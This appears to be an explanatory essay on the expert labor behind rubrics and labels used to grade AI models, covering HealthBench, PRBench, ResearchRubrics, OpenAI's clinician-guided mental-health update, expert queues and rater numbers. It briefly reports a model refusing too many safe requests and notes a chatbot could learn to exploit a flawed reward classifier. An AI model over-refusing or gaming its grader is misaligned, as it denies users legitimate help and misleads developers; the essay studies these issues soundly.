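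Google trained the classifier to screen ads, not to provide a reward for training a chatbot. A classifier that is useful for screening may not be accurate enough to serve as a reward, because the chatbot would learn to repeat whatever the classifier wrongly approved. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how few labels can teach a classifier a policy than about how few can produce a safe grader.

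### The people behind written criteria

Three published sets of criteria give some idea of how much expert labor it takes to write a separate rubric for each prompt. All three are tests of AI models, but a developer could use similar criteria as a reward.

| Dataset | People | Prompts | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 262 physicians | 5,000 | 48,562 |
| PRBench | 182 legal and finance professionals | 1,100 | 19,356 |
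| ResearchRubrics | Three for each prompt | 101 | 2,593 |

HealthBench drew its physicians from 60 countries, according to the news site TechRound, and its conversations cover 49 languages. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), built at Scale AI, required a law degree for legal questions. For finance it required a master's degree, a CFA qualification or at least six years' experience. One professional wrote each question and its 10 to 30 criteria, and a second reviewed and edited them.

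Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also mostly at Scale AI, built *ResearchRubrics* to test systems that search the web and write long reports. They report more than 2,800 hours of human labor, or about 28 hours per prompt and 65 minutes per criterion. At $50 an hour, the median advertised rate for AI training work, that labor would cost about $140,000.

The clinicians in the study by Shah and colleagues, by contrast, spent about 18 minutes on each accepted rubric. The ResearchRubrics total covers the work of three people on each prompt and its rubric. One drafted them, a second sent them back for revision until both people were satisfied, and a third did a final independent review. The total may also include the time nine annotators spent grading 303 long reports, which required almost 7,800 separate verdicts. Even so, the contrast shows that the number of criteria is a poor guide to the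 hours of work involved.

"Expert" can also mean different things. Sharma and colleagues use it for people with a strong background in science or engineering who are good at designing and evaluating tasks. They worked only in fields they knew, but didn't necessarily specialize in the subject of each prompt. Many more people could do this work than could write PRBench's legal criteria.

Even when qualified people write criteria carefully, others may apply them differently. Independent experts endorsed 93.9% of PRBench's criteria as accurate, relevant and well constructed. But when two experts graded the same answers, their agreement was only 0.589, compared with about 0.8 for Google's experts on the same scale. The small model o4-mini agreed with the experts slightly more than they agreed with each other, at 0.603. The check covered 101 tasks with two answers each, so the two experts made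 about 7,100 judgments, assuming rubrics of average length.

### What an edit reopens

Most of this labor is needed only once. Suppose the developer of a set like ResearchRubrics changes how reports should handle weak sources, and this affects one criterion for each of the 101 prompts. At 65 minutes per criterion, the rewriting would take about 109 hours, or 4% of the original labor. The true figure would probably be lower, because the prompts already exist.

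Rubrics can also become outdated even when the developer's policy stays the same. Changes in tax law could make some of PRBench's criteria wrong. Its questions span 114 countries, so no single lawyer or accountant could find all the affected criteria.

Having a language model polish the criteria may create new problems. When Sharma and colleagues had one expand their criteria with extra qualifiers and examples, agreement between the graders and people, measured by F1, fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Short examples in the experts' own criteria, however, raised agreement by one to three points. The people presumably graded the reports using the original wording, so the fall may partly show that the model had changed what the criteria meant. That would be just as serious for a developer who wanted to clarify a rule without changing it.

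Developers can take some criteria from existing expert writing instead of commissioning experts to write new ones. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes ResearchQA, a set of 21,400 questions across 75 research fields whose criteria come partly from published survey articles. At about 7.5 criteria per question, it has roughly 160,000 criteria, more than three times as many as HealthBench. This approach works for established facts but not for rules a developer has just invented, because survey articles don't contain them.

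Better-designed criteria can reduce labeling time without reducing the number of judgments. In *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*, Metwally and McDuff (2025) replaced ratings on a multi-point scale with precise yes-or-no questions about model responses on diabetes, heart disease and obesity. There were too many questions for people to practically answer, so the team had Gemini remove those irrelevant to each response. The remaining questions took about half as long as the original ratings and produced more agreement, for both experts and non-experts.

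Gemini identified relevant questions with only 77% accuracy, measured against the majority view of three medical experts, but the gain in agreement remained. Non-experts might therefore take over some of the work once experts have broken a judgment into simple questions. However, non-experts could agree with each other and still be wrong, so experts would need to check a sample of their answers.

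### Clinicians and ChatGPT

OpenAI's October 2025 update on mental health is the clearest published case of a behavior change that drew on experts. It involved more than 170 clinicians from a standing pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, who had practiced in 60 countries. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe good and bad responses in sensitive conversations. It used these guides to teach the model and to measure the results.

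In the clinicians' reviews, the new model gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o. OpenAI estimates from recent ChatGPT use that responses falling short of its guides became 65% to 80% less common. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the second uses a newer model as its baseline and the clinicians reviewed especially difficult conversations. But only the clinicians' reviews test the model independently of OpenAI's automated measures.

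The company doesn't report hours or pay for this work, so its cost is unknown. It is also unclear whether written criteria moved the work to clinicians. Crowdworkers comparing two answers to a person with signs of mania would also have needed expert guidance, and in the earlier clinical example, physicians did most of the work whichever method the developer used. Qualified people can be scarce because of the subject, even when the developer never writes a rubric.

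OpenAI has returned to the same people for other projects. Becker's reported in *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI* that 260 physicians helped develop ChatGPT Health, and a spokesperson said many of them had also worked on HealthBench. Returning experts probably need less training and judge more consistently, but they also bring the same assumptions to several products.

### Errors, values and queues

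When 40 contractors share a set of comparisons equally, one person who misreads the rule affects 2.5% of the labels, but when two experts split a calibration set of 200 answers, that person affects half. If staff then rewrite the grader's instructions to match those labels, the grader will repeat the mistake on every relevant answer in the training run.

Even a large group of annotators can make the same mistakes when they share flawed instructions. OpenAI found this when its model trained on human data refused too many safe requests.

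Relying on fewer experts affects the values built into the grader as well as its accuracy. A clinician can recognize signs of mania that most people would miss. But how readily a chatbot should interrupt a conversation to suggest professional help depends partly on judgments about autonomy and acceptable risk, and medical training gives no special authority on those. Once a few experts' answer becomes part of the grader, it affects how the chatbot responds to every user in that situation. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

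Chakrabarti and colleagues explain that policy teams on large platforms write rules that leave frontline reviewers as little discretion as possible. Annotators following a developer's detailed instructions are in a similar position, applying rules they didn't choose. Moving from thousands of labels to a few hundred therefore removes many people who applied the policy, but fewer who had any say in it.

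Those who do have a say can become a bottleneck. According to Chakrabarti and colleagues, expert policy teams work too slowly to examine more than a tiny fraction of moderation decisions. Similar delays could hold up edits. Suppose 20 psychiatrists each work two hours a week, and each clinical edit takes 150 hours of their time. They need 3.75 weeks per edit. If requests arrive at random and the group handles them one at a time, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before work begins:

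average wait = u × S / (2 × (1 − u))

Here S is the time per edit and u is the share of the group's capacity in use. With one request every five weeks on average, u is 0.75 and the wait is about six weeks. With one every four weeks, u is 0.94 and the wait is about 28 weeks. Requesting easy edits slightly more often can therefore create a long wait for experts to check them. A developer can shorten the wait by combining edits, so that experts read each answer only once.

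Fewer labels also mean that fewer people have to look at disturbing material. Google's experiment suggests how much exposure might fall. About 5% of the crowd-labeled ads broke the policy, so crowdworkers made around 5,000 judgments on violating ads. About 40% of the curated ads broke it. If pairs of experts judged all 650 ads for the easier task, they made about 520 such judgments, roughly a tenth as many.

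The remaining labelers see violations more often. An expert who reads all 650 curated ads sees about 260 violations, while a crowdworker who reads 650 ads from the ordinary set sees about 33. Clickbait is mostly harmless to read, but a team using this method on graphic violence or child abuse would expose a few experts to much more of that material.

### Spreading the judgment more widely

Developers can depend less on individual experts by having several people judge each answer. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, tested how many raters are enough. Their team at Google built a simulator from real ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and chatbot safety. The team varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, then checked how reliably they could tell two models apart with each design.

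Reliable results often needed more than ten raters per item, rather than the usual one to five. About 1,000 judgments in total could still be enough if they were balanced well between the number of items and the number of raters per item. Adding items helps most when the aim is to match the majority view, but capturing the range of opinion requires more raters.

Adding raters cancels much of the saving when the raters are physicians. If ten physicians each judged 100 answers, they would make 1,000 judgments. At five minutes per judgment and $100 an hour, this would take 83 hours and cost $8,300, compared with 50 hours and $5,000 for the labels in the clinical example. In a narrow specialty, recruiting ten physicians may be harder than paying for their time.

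Once a team has collected labels, it can publish how often its labelers disagreed at almost no extra cost. OpenAI reported how often its clinicians agreed, and Google used its experts' agreement as the ceiling for its model. Such figures give readers reason not to treat a grader's standard as settled fact. They would be more useful if developers also published examples of the disputed cases and said which side they took, because an average doesn't show whose view prevailed.

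The developer can consult people who aren't experts on questions of values. One dataset in Korn and Welty's study has ratings of offensiveness from 4,309 people in 21 countries, balanced by gender and age. A small consultation, in which ten people each judge 100 boundary cases at one minute per judgment, would cost around $270 at about $16 an hour including a recruitment fee. The participants would have to read the difficult material, and the developer would still have to decide what to do when they disagreed.
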